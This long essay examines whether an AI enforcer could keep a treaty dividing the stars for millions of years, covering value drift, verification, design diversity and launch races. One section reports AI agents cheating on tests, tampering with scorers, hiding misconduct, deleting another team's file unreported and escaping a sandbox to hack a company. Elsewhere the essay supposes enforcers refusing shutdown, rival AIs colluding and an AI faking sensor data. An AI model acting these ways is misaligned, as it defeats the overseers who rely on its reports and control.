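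Even a well-made AI might change with experience. It has to learn about new weapons and new colonies, and if its values are mixed up with its knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning could alter those values. Error correction would not prevent this, because the hardware would be working perfectly.

The institution could respond by regularly resetting its AIs to a state it had already tested. It could also have less experienced copies check the work of any AI that must spend years on one problem. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, describe the situation differently to each, and compare their answers. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

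Suppose that after ten thousand years, the working enforcer decides to ban all large mirrors near the Sun. Nine fresh copies of the original hear the evidence, and eight conclude that the code doesn't justify a ban. The institution would have good reason to suspect drift and reset the enforcer.

Such tests might miss an AI that behaves well until it sees something its testers can't produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI whenever such an input appears, and examining its internal reasoning directly. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could make its AIs transparent enough.

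Some ideas might reliably change the AIs' values no matter how carefully the institution presented them. A very cautious institution could keep its AIs away from those ideas, or even stop everyone from pursuing philosophy and new technology. An unjust division could then last because the enforcer prevented anyone from working out what was wrong with it.

Distance makes drift harder to control. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution with a complex goal would want a central authority to interpret it, so that all its AIs follow the same judgment. Nightwatchmen in different galaxies can't wait for a central ruling, so each would have to carry fresh copies of that authority and consult them locally.

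### Preventing disruption

The last part of the argument assumes that the institution is already dominant, in which case natural disasters would be a small threat to it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that such disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a million years. But large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole planet mainly by blocking the sunlight that plants need, and AIs with nuclear power or enough stored fuel could keep running.

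Hostile people and rival AIs are more dangerous. But if the institution could make AIs with few resources, it could assign one to watch each person using only a small part of its economy. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The main exception is an alien civilisation, which might be stronger than the institution when the two met, but Finnveden and colleagues expect such a meeting is probably billions of years away.

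They consider the first and third steps solid and are less certain about the second. They know of no credible objection that rules out complete stability, but they can't show that they have found every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. An enforcer that lets people settle other stars gives up the safest option, because settlers and their machines have to deal with new conditions. All these estimates rest on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, and nobody has run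 any AI for even a century.

### From ten years to a million

MacAskill applies the argument to treaties. Two countries could store copies of their enforcer in many places and use the original to check later versions. They would also have to verify that every military and police AI on both sides would obey the treaty. He thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to understand an AI's internal workings well enough. He adds that the treaty need not last forever.

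A regime doesn't need the technology for permanent rule when it begins. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty years to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Lasting more than a million years in this way takes seventeen periods. If the leaders have a 0.9 probability of keeping power through each period, their probability of keeping it through all seventeen is only about 0.17. If their risk of losing power instead starts at 0.1 and halves each period, that probability is about 0.81. Leaders will therefore probably lose power eventually unless they keep strengthening their hold on it, in which case they may last indefinitely.

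MacAskill thinks the upheavals of the past are weak evidence against this, because a system can change unpredictably and still settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball does. He estimates that the expected variance in how good the future will be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That is a personal judgment, and much of it depends on AGI arriving within a few decades and enormously speeding up technological progress.

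### A faithful enforcer with an unfair code

If someone captures the enforcer, the original treaty at least shows what they have changed. The treaty offers no such evidence when the enforcer upholds a division that was unfair from the start. The safeguards against capture can also make the unfairness harder to correct, because a reformer has to win over as many key-holders as someone trying to capture the enforcer would.

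In July 2026 a critic raised a version of this objection to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, whose epilogue lets people sell their claims on space. The critic argued that this would turn the wealth people happened to have when AGI arrived into permanent ownership of galaxies. The critic compared it with Russia after the Soviet collapse, when citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade a few people controlled much of the wealth.

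The critic is more concerned about lifespans than luxury. A larger mansion soon stops making its owner much happier. But someone with a thousand galaxies has roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as someone with one, and could keep a mind running roughly a thousand times as long. Both would live extremely long lives by today's standards, but the poorer one would die far earlier.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge about how a wealth gap might become permanent. Once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, everyone's capital will grow at the same rate. If the owner of a thousand galaxies and the owner of one both became a million times richer, the first would still have a thousand times as much as the second.

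In the past, poor people could narrow such gaps by striking, rebelling or voting for taxes. A strike achieves nothing when AI does all the work, and an enforcer of property rights would treat a rebellion that seized galaxies as theft. Whether taxes remained possible would depend on the code. If the code gave half the galaxies to A as a state, A's voters could still redistribute them among themselves. If it gave individuals permanent, untaxable titles, the enforcer would have to protect those titles against the voters too.

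The AI Futures Project defends its scenario by arguing that everyone in it would be rich by present standards and that governments are unlikely to accept massive redistribution. The critic agrees with both points and thinks humanity would be lucky to get that future, but doesn't accept that these points make permanent inequality tolerable. The critic also fears that, before AGI arrives, people who expect it to set their share permanently might take reckless risks to get rich first and oppose any safety rule that delayed them. The project itself recognises the related danger that people will compete for bargaining power when they should be cooperating to reduce risks.

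A faithful enforcer still leaves one way to correct an unfair division, because it prevents theft but allows gifts. In a hundred years, A's voters might decide to give some of their galaxies to C. Even without an enforcer, defence dominance might keep the first owners in place, but they too could choose to share.

MacAskill gives reasons to doubt that the first owners' views would change over time. The owners might live indefinitely, so a more generous generation would never replace them. They might also be able to alter their own minds to make some beliefs or preferences permanent. Even if they died, they could design descendants who shared their views. The enforcer would then protect a division that its winners had made themselves unable to question.

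### Doubts that it would last

Robin Hanson, whose model predicts a race for space unless a singleton prevents it, doubts that a world government would work well for long. In *Will World Government Rot?* he observes that many large systems become harder to change as they age. Programmers add to software until its parts are so entangled that someone has to rewrite it from scratch. Laws grow more complicated, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. He later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states decayed with age.

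Resetting an AI to its original state would remove the entanglement but also erase what the AI had learned. An enforcer restored to its 2040 version might not recognise a launch method invented in 3040. Hanson wonders whether keeping the system very simple, with few connections between its parts, would be enough. A nightwatchman with a short code might meet that condition better than a government responsible for everything.

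The decay of a bad enforcer would not necessarily help people either. If the enforcer became too weak to stop launches, the race it was supposed to prevent could begin. If it lost the ability to adapt long before it became weak, people might spend thousands of years under an inflexible enforcer that could still defeat them.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson predicts that a world government using today's methods probably wouldn't last long, but he worries that a competent one with bad goals could. His example is a world run by futarchy, a system he proposed in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. If its goals were to preserve itself and please its residents, it might suppress every rival while a comfortable population shrank towards extinction. A superintelligent enforcer could be at least as competent as a betting market.

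Hanson also fears that a world government might forbid colonising the universe. An enforcer created to protect A's and B's shares has a reason to allow lawful launches, since the shares are of little use if nobody can reach them. But its makers might care more about preventing drift. Stability is easiest to guarantee for a civilisation that stays on Earth and never changes, so an extremely cautious enforcer might keep postponing the first launch.

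In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Hanson denies that immortality leads to stable values, since cities and clubs can outlive all their members and their values still change. He is also sceptical that one AI could suddenly gain a large enough lead to take over the world. Even if one power ruled the Earth for a very long time, he expects it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

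These objections work better against a simple argument from immortality than against the case made by Finnveden and colleagues, which also relies on resets and tests that no city can perform on its citizens. Hanson's scepticism about a sudden takeover also applies less here, because A and B would deliberately give the enforcer its dominance. An end after a billion years would be little comfort, since that is about 200,000 times as long as people have had writing.

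An enforcer's values might drift despite every precaution, and preventing this is the step that Finnveden and colleagues are least sure of. A dictator's death at least gives reformers a chance to compete for power, but an enforcer whose values drifted would still have all its weapons, and its new values could easily be worse than its old ones. In a network of nightwatchmen, copies that drifted in different directions might also fight one another.

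More hopefully, AIs that keep thinking about ethics might all reach similar conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues take this possibility seriously and accept that it would limit their argument, because an institution that allowed such thinking could not hold on to just any values. An enforcer might then recognise that its division was unjust. But an institution could avoid this by refusing to investigate ethical questions, and A and B might insist on that, since each would worry that the enforcer's new conclusions would favour the other.

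### Permanence as a protection

Some things may be worth making permanent. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights, and point out that without some lasting protection, a later regime could lock in something worse. They suggest that an institution might resist all change except through a few processes that people had endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies within itself, which would reduce the danger of having no outside competitors.

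MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox," in which society must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that MacAskill underestimates the risk that any central power strong enough to limit competition between values will impose its own.

Suppose the code guarantees every colony a free vote once a century on how it governs itself. To protect that vote, the nightwatchman needs enough force to defeat a local dictator. Anyone who captured the nightwatchman could use the same force to cancel the vote. Hanson's objection is therefore serious, but without a nightwatchman the colony would have to defeat the dictator by itself.

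The case for permanence is stronger for some parts of the code than for others. A and B can be fairly confident that their descendants will not want anyone to seize their stars by force. They have much less reason to expect that a list of owners drawn up in the year of the treaty will still seem fair in a million years, especially to people who were not on it.

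## Ways to limit the enforcer's power

A and B may want a lasting ban on stealing stars and still fear the AI that enforces it. They could restrict what the enforcer may do, what it may learn and how long it keeps its power. Or they could try to manage without a supreme enforcer.

### A short code

The simplest limit is a short list of offences. The enforcer acts only against these, so it would leave A's cancelled election alone. The list doesn't make the enforcer any weaker, but it forbids the enforcer from using its power for other purposes.

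Forethought would give its nightwatchmen three rules to enforce: respect property, don't destroy the universe, and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. It warns that a long code that is hard to change could block moral and social progress, while a very short one would let people follow the letter of the law and still do what the law was meant to prevent.

Suppose the code bans B from sending probes to A's stars. B could get around the ban by sending thousands of harmless-looking parts that assemble themselves into a probe on arrival. If the drafters instead ban anything that might help someone settle A's stars, the enforcer gains authority over ordinary cargo, and perhaps over radio messages, since a message could contain the plans for a probe.

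Even a well-drafted code is useful only if the AI follows it. Forethought thinks nobody should trust any government with a nightwatchman's surveillance powers today, because a government could use tools for finding terrorists to find dissidents too. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably stick to a precisely defined job, and it supports the proposal only if such guarantees are in place.

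### What a proof can guarantee

Ordinary testing runs a program on some inputs and checks the results. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property on every input it covers, and a computer checks each step of the proof. This used to take experts years, so few projects could do it.

AI made formal software verification much cheaper in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

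According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 places where a test program feeds data into one of the libraries. At each of these, the program will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. But the proofs describe a mathematical model of a processor and operating system, and a real chip can have faults that the model leaves out. The proofs also don't show that a library gives the right answers, so a program that opened every photograph upside down could still pass.

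Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification (the precise statement of what the program should do). As AI makes proofs easier to produce, they argue, choosing the right specification and assumptions becomes the hard part. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

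Part of an enforcer could be ordinary software of this kind. Forethought quotes a suggestion by Avi Parrack that an enforcement system might combine provably safe AIs with narrow, programmed mechanisms. For example, the enforcer's weapons might fire only after a small program confirmed that a craft had left without a permit and was heading for someone else's star. Engineers could probably prove that the program would never let the weapons fire otherwise. But the program would depend on its sensors. An AI trying to attack A's capital could fake sensor data showing a forbidden launch, or build other weapons that the program didn't control.

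The AI itself is much harder to verify. Programmers write a library's instructions and can say what each part is for, but a neural network's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well on its training tasks. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers whether it will keep a treaty. Engineers could prove that the computer multiplies the numbers correctly, but the same proof would hold for an enforcer that would break the treaty. Verifying the 123 libraries required only a definition of a crash, while proving the AI faithful would require a mathematical definition of upholding the treaty in every situation it might meet, including ones the engineers had never imagined.

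Testing can't fill the gap either. If each nightwatchman's chance of failing has to be less than one in a hundred billion, engineers would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that limit. Each trial would have to represent a nightwatchman's whole working life.

### How well AI agents keep rules today

The AI security startup Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Each model goes through 25 scenarios, with every variant repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, assigned to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

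In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed results for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The highest rate Faisal reports is 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even at 0.8 per cent, an agent that made a thousand such decisions independently would almost certainly cheat at least once.

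Explicit rules help limit an AI's misconduct, but they are not enough. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. This reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but it made four models cheat more. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test. Similarly, a treaty's drafters could ban one misuse of the enforcer's power, and the AI could find another.

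Overseers also cannot rely on an AI to admit misconduct. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

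In a more serious case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The article also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

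Cheating on a test is very different from betraying a treaty, and nobody trained these agents to be enforcers. The large gap between the best and worst models also suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But none of the 20 models kept the rules every time, and a low cheating rate in tests is not proof that an agent will always keep them. Forethought's own condition would probably rule out deploying a nightwatchman built with today's methods.

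### Inspections that reveal only violations

Structured transparency means designing surveillance so that an inspection reveals the answer to one question and nothing else. A sniffer dog, for example, can show the police which suitcase contains drugs without showing them what is in the others. Forethought points to structured transparency as a sketch of how an AI with a precisely defined job might work.

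In one of B's factories, for example, a sealed computer could read all the production records, check them for probe parts, send out a single "yes" or "no", and then wipe its memory. This would limit the information the enforcer held, so anyone who captured it would still get its weapons but no files on dissidents, trade secrets or ministers' private lives.

The protection depends on who can change the question. If a captor secretly replaced "Is anyone building a probe?" with "Is anyone planning a strike?", outsiders would still see only a "yes" or "no". Inspectors from A and B would therefore need to check the sealed computer's program regularly. If the program doesn't need a learned system to recognise a probe, it is ordinary software that engineers might be able to verify.

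False alarms could also undo much of the privacy. Suppose a colony has a million factories, the enforcer inspects each one every day, and one inspection in a million wrongly reports a violation. That is about 365 false alarms a year. If the enforcer searches a factory thoroughly after every alarm and real violations happen once a century, it will search about 36,500 compliant factories for every one in violation.

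An innocent owner would find it hard to challenge an accusation, because the computer would have wiped the evidence. The owner could disprove the accusation only by opening the factory and revealing the secrets the system was supposed to protect. A superintelligence might also work out many of those secrets from outside by observing the factory's power use, waste heat and deliveries.

### Different designs for the same code

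Each nightwatchman would be the strongest force in its star system, and if they were all identical, a single bug could affect every one. Forethought suggests building them in very different ways to enforce the same rules. A hacker who found a weakness in one design would then control only the regions that used it.

Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. If the whole of settled space relies on one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of it is badly guarded. Now suppose ten regions of equal size use ten independent designs. The chance that at least one region is badly guarded is

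1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or 9.6 per cent. The chance that all ten are badly guarded is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

On average, 1 per cent of space is badly guarded in either case. Using more designs makes a small failure more likely and a total failure much less likely. For a treaty about property, that is probably better, because A would rather accept a 9.6 per cent risk of trouble in one or more regions than a 1 per cent risk of losing everything, provided that thieves in a badly guarded region can't easily spread to the others.

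The exchange is terrible if a single colony can destroy the universe, because one badly guarded region is then enough. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of an about 25 per cent chance that people could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. If Binder's estimate is right, the best number of designs depends partly on whether vacuum decay can be triggered, which physicists don't yet know.

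The designs might also share flaws. In the last column of the table, half of each design's risk comes from a mistake that would affect all ten.

| | One design | Ten independent designs | Ten designs, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one region is badly guarded | 1% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| Chance that every region is badly guarded | 1% | Almost zero | 0.5% |
| Average share of space badly guarded | 1% | 1% | 1% |

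If the designs share half the risk, using ten of them only halves the chance that all ten fail. Today's AIs give some reason to expect shared flaws. In Gray Swan's test, the models came from several companies, and all of them cheated at least occasionally. Ten nightwatchmen designed with the help of the same superintelligence might have even more in common. Different designs also offer no protection against a mistake in the code that all ten enforce.

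A and B could also put three designs in every colony and give each a third of the weapons, so that any two could defeat the third. The colony would then be badly guarded only if two of the designs were flawed, which has about a 0.03 per cent chance if the flaws are independent. But this works only if the three AIs don't conspire. In the AI Futures Project's three-way scenario, rival AIs strike a deal in which humanity loses three-quarters of space.

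### Switching off when regions part

An enforcer that will eventually switch itself off is less frightening than a permanent one. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers have reached every accessible star system and, ideally, once the expansion of space has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another.

Unlike a fixed date such as 2045, that moment would not start a race, because nobody could reach anybody else's stars. A disaster in one region also couldn't spread to the rest. Forethought adds that, on plausible theories of cosmology, the vast majority of people who ever live might be born after this point. In that case, only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance, and the fraction would be even smaller if civilisations first lay dormant for billions of years.

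If travel beyond the nearest few dozen galaxies becomes impossible in about 150 billion years, the nightwatchmen would have to work for more than ten times the present age of the universe. Even then, gravity will keep the Milky Way, Andromeda and their neighbours together, so colonists in this group will always be able to reach one another. Either the nightwatchmen there never switch off, or the colonists must eventually manage without them.

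The enforcer also has to carry out its own shutdown. If somebody had captured it or its values had drifted, it might refuse, and nobody nearby would be strong enough to force it. A physical timer could cut off its power supply, but the enforcer would have to replace the timer many times over 150 billion years, and could install one that never went off. Forethought concedes that shutting down the enforcer would do nothing to prevent suffering in the isolated regions.

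### Temporary terms

Expiry could instead apply to the people who control the enforcer. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought's William MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every twenty years. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill considers temporary terms especially attractive for questions people aren't yet wise enough to settle, including how to use the resources of space.

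Fast-thinking AIs might fit centuries of political change into twenty years, so MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after computers have done a certain amount of work rather than after a fixed number of years. But if B disliked the terms, it could make the law expire sooner by running pointless calculations.

The satellite organisation Intelsat is the best precedent for temporary terms. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the 1964 agreements gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members still disagreed after 60 days, so that the Europeans couldn't block a decision forever.

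In 1964, the United States promised to renegotiate later in return for quick and favourable terms, and it kept the promise. Talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They ended the American majority by capping the country's share of votes at 40 per cent, however much it used the system, and took the management away from COMSAT, an American company that the US government had set up.

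Similar terms would reduce the founders' power over the enforcer, particularly their power to interpret and amend its code, but would leave the division itself in force.

But the United States had good reasons to compromise over satellites. It wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War, and it needed them to build ground stations or let Americans build them. It also couldn't use a communications satellite to defeat anyone who objected to its majority. A country with a majority on an enforcer's council might need nobody's cooperation and could use the enforcer to keep its majority. The Intelsat model is therefore most promising while the enforcer is still being built and each side can stop the project by withdrawing.

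### Dividing the stars in stages

The AI 2040 supplement discusses having the powers release 10 per cent of space's resources now, another 10 per cent after a century and another 10 per cent after a millennium. A mistake in the first division would then affect only a tenth of the total. Staging the release would mainly limit the power of the founders, who could no longer settle everything at once. On rules for AI research, a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* similarly argues that people who are very uncertain should favour plans they can amend later.

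Releasing the prize in stages could also make the treaty easier to enforce, because it brings back the repetition that the original race for the stars lacked. Suppose the first release is 10 per cent of the prize, and A and B each expect half of every release. A power that steals its rival's half of the first release gains 5 per cent of the whole prize. If the penalty is to receive nothing from later releases, it loses 45 per cent. Cheating would leave it worse off, and the enforcer wouldn't have to recapture any settled stars.

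However, the penalty works only if the enforcer can keep the cheat away from the unreleased stars, which at first make up 90 per cent of space and have no owners to help defend them.

The timetable matters too. If each release date is ten times later than the one before, the tenth comes after ten billion years. By then the Sun will have died, and many galaxies that are reachable today will have moved out of range.

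One critic of AI 2040 would instead release only the space within 1,000 light-years now and leave each later shell, another 1,000 light-years deep, to a future competition or civic process. The first sphere contains very roughly ten million stars, about one in ten thousand of the Milky Way's, so an unfair first division would do much less damage. No probe can reach its edge in less than a thousand years, which gives people at least that long to agree on how to divide the next shell.

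They might still fail to agree, in which case the next shell would stay empty or the enforcer would have to decide. The rule for sharing later releases would shape how everyone behaved in the meantime. If shares depended on population, A and B would have a reason to create as many citizens as possible, perhaps by copying digital ones. If shares depended on wealth or military strength, they would compete for those instead.

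### Enforcement by the parties themselves

Every limit so far leaves at least one very powerful enforcer in place. A and B could do without one if each could protect its own stars. This would remove the enforcer's supremacy and most of the danger of somebody capturing it.

It could work if defence is strong enough. Suppose conquering a settled star system uses up ten times the resources the defender has there. B would end up poorer if it spent ten systems' worth of resources to gain one, so it would have good reason to leave A's stars alone even if nobody ordered it to.

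But the same advantage protects a thief who reaches an empty star first and fortifies it. Mutual enforcement can therefore protect settled stars, but it doesn't prevent the race for empty ones that A and B wanted an enforcer to stop.

A and B could use a strong enforcer only for the launches, and rely on self-defence once their settlers had arrived. The enforcer would check that every probe leaving the solar system was heading for its owner's stars. But a probe might change course after it left, and the colony it founded might later send its own probes to stars that were still undefended. A and B would have to control both, or accept some theft of stars at the frontier.

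Self-defence also can't protect colonies from a neighbour who can destroy everything, or people from torture by their own government. For these reasons, Forethought rejects leaving colonies entirely to themselves, arguing that even rare disasters become statistically inevitable among so many star systems. A treaty that only protected property might eventually work without a supreme enforcer, but one that also had to prevent those disasters probably would not.

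## What a race to launch would cost

If A and B never agree on an enforcer, each will spend heavily to build probes as fast as it can and arrive first. One may end up ruling the other, and settlers will leave before anyone has decided what they are allowed to do with their stars. Some of these problems are probably less serious than they sound.

### Paying for speed

Suppose A and B each own 100 units of resources, and an unhurried launch to every reachable star takes 1 unit. If both spend 1, their probes arrive together and they split the stars. If A spends 2, its probes fly faster and reach every star first, so B spends 3, and they keep outspending each other until both have spent all 100. Their probes then arrive together again and they split the same stars as before, but they have nothing left at home.

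The last steps of this contest buy very little speed. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes a civilisation that can turn any matter into energy. If it builds a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, the probes travel at

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. The table shows how much mass this takes for each kilogram of probe, including the probe itself.

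| Mass used per kilogram of probe | Share of light speed | Time to travel 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 86.6% | 1,155 years |
| 10 kg | 99.5% | 1,005 years |
| 100 kg | 99.995% | 1,000.05 years |

Using 100 kilograms instead of 10 shortens a thousand-year journey by five years. Without a rival, hardly anyone would think that worth the extra 90 kilograms, but in a race those five years could decide who owns the star.

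Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can fly and survive. Once both sides reach that limit, they can still launch more probes, in the hope that one arrives slightly earlier or that a rival's probe fails on the way. Sandberg compares these extra probes to lottery tickets. In principle, two determined rivals could spend any amount on them.

Still, the first launch can use up only what A and B own, which is at most the solar system. Sandberg puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at about 10²², so losing one would hardly matter. Settlers would waste much of the reachable universe's resources only if they repeated the race at star after star.

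### Hanson's wildfire

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race that repeats. Colonists land at a star, build up an economy, and launch "seeds" towards more distant stars, where new colonists do the same. Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so whoever lands in a system first keeps it.

The average number of seeds from one colony that survive the flight is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

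Here *R* is the wealth the colony has available for seeds, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive. A colony with a million units of wealth can launch 100,000 seeds at ten units each. If one in 50,000 survives, the colony founds two more.

This growth can't last at the frontier. A rival colony could launch earlier, with only half a million units, and still found one new colony. Its descendants would pull ahead and take the empty stars first. Competition therefore pushes the leading colonies to the point where, on average, only one seed from each star survives. They spend the rest of their wealth on seeds that die on the way.

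This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. Hanson assumes that colonists have varied values, that colonies act independently, and that the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest to take over the frontier. If one group advances at 90 per cent of the speed of light and another at 80 per cent, the first will be 1,000 light-years ahead after 10,000 years. Colonists who spend their wealth on science or comfort may live well, but they stop reaching new stars. The frontier is left to colonists with what Forethought calls "locust" value systems, who want only to acquire and consume.

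Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks. Frontier colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and then move on, so they might leave most starlight uncollected. Slower settlers might later use what they left behind. Hanson offered the model partly to explain how colonists could have passed through our region long ago and left it looking empty.

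The pressure for speed might also be weaker away from the frontier. On a mailing list in 1998, Wei Dai suggested that competing regions would concentrate their resources at their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

The argument depends on the absence of property rights, and a division of space would create them. If A and B agreed on who owned what before the first launch and could enforce the agreement, a colony would gain nothing by reaching someone else's star first. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

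### Six hours of sunlight

Hanson's colonists advance in many hops, and each hop gives the fastest another chance to pull ahead. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that settlers could skip most of these hops. A probe coasts for most of its journey, so reaching a distant galaxy takes little more energy than reaching a near one. One solar system could send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe could build others to settle the stars around it. With only two or three generations of probes, locust values would have little time to spread.

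Armstrong and Sandberg imagine machines that take Mercury apart in about 31 years and use the material to build a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In one version of the launch, fusion-powered probes leave at 80 per cent of the speed of light, two for each of 762 million galaxies. Each carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. The launch needs about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the swarm captures a third and the launchers pass on half, so the launch takes

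1.4 × 10³⁰ / (3.8 × 10²⁶ × ⅓ × ½) ≈ 22,000 seconds

or about six hours.

The assumption that a 30-gram machine could start a civilisation is bold. If the machines weighed 500 tons instead, launching them would use between 754 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output, depending on the type of rocket. Even 11,400 years is about two millionths of the Sun's remaining lifetime.

Dust is a more serious problem. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore send 40 probes to each galaxy in their fastest designs. They admit that probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies bound to ours by gravity, if space contained ten times as many large grains as they assume.

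The six-hour figure assumes no rival. The nightwatchman essay from Forethought warns that racers might use much more energy, but how much depends on whether anyone could quickly harvest most of a star's energy, which the essay leaves open. Stars release their energy slowly. If A and B raced for a century and captured all the Sun's light, they would use only about one fifty-millionth of the energy it has left to release. They could use far more if they could convert the Sun's matter directly into energy, as Sandberg assumes, but nobody knows how to do that on such a scale.

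Even so, Sandberg expects little waste. He considers probes so fast that each carries 100 million times the energy contained in its own mass. To power them, settlers would have to gather resources from a region 464 times as wide as the one needed for probes at 87 per cent of the speed of light, with about 100 million times the volume. One solar system is enough for the slower launch, so 100 million would be enough for the faster one, which is still a tiny fraction of 10²² stars.

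He worries more about the rules than about the fuel, because settlers who have lost contact with one another can't agree on new rules. Bad rules, or none at all, could therefore cause major waste later. He cites an argument that resources may be up to 10³⁰ times more useful in the far future than now. If that is even roughly right, colonies that used up their stars early to keep up with their neighbours would lose nearly all the value those stars could have had.

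### What a small lead wins

A race could waste very little and still leave one side with nothing. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups start from the same place at the same time, but one has more resources. The richer group sends the same kind of probe to every star the poorer group is aiming for and uses its surplus to make each probe slightly faster, so its probes always arrive first.

Suppose A has 10 per cent more resources than B. B builds 30 per cent of its mass into probes, which travel at 95.4 per cent of the speed of light. A builds the same number of identical probes, and its extra energy gets them to 96.2 per cent. A's probes reach a star 1,000 light-years away about nine years before B's, and the Andromeda galaxy about 22,000 years before. Because A's probes arrive first, B gets none of the stars, even though it began with nearly half of all the resources.

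B could instead send fewer, faster probes to a handful of good targets. But if A finds out, it can do the same and still win. Sandberg concludes that the richer group wins unless the other surprises it, which gives the weaker side a strong reason for secrecy.

A rich group can also lose by heading straight for a distant target instead of taking nearby stars first. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups want to reach a destination 200 light-years away. The first has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources, flies directly at 83 per cent of the speed of light, and arrives after 240 years. The second could fly directly at only 55 per cent of the speed of light, which would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and gathers their resources, it can then fly faster and arrive after 214 years.

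Better engines complicate the timing. If a delay of *d* years would raise a probe's speed from *v*₁ to *v*₂, and the target is at distance *L*, the later probe arrives first when

*L*/*v*₁ − *L*/*v*₂ > *d*

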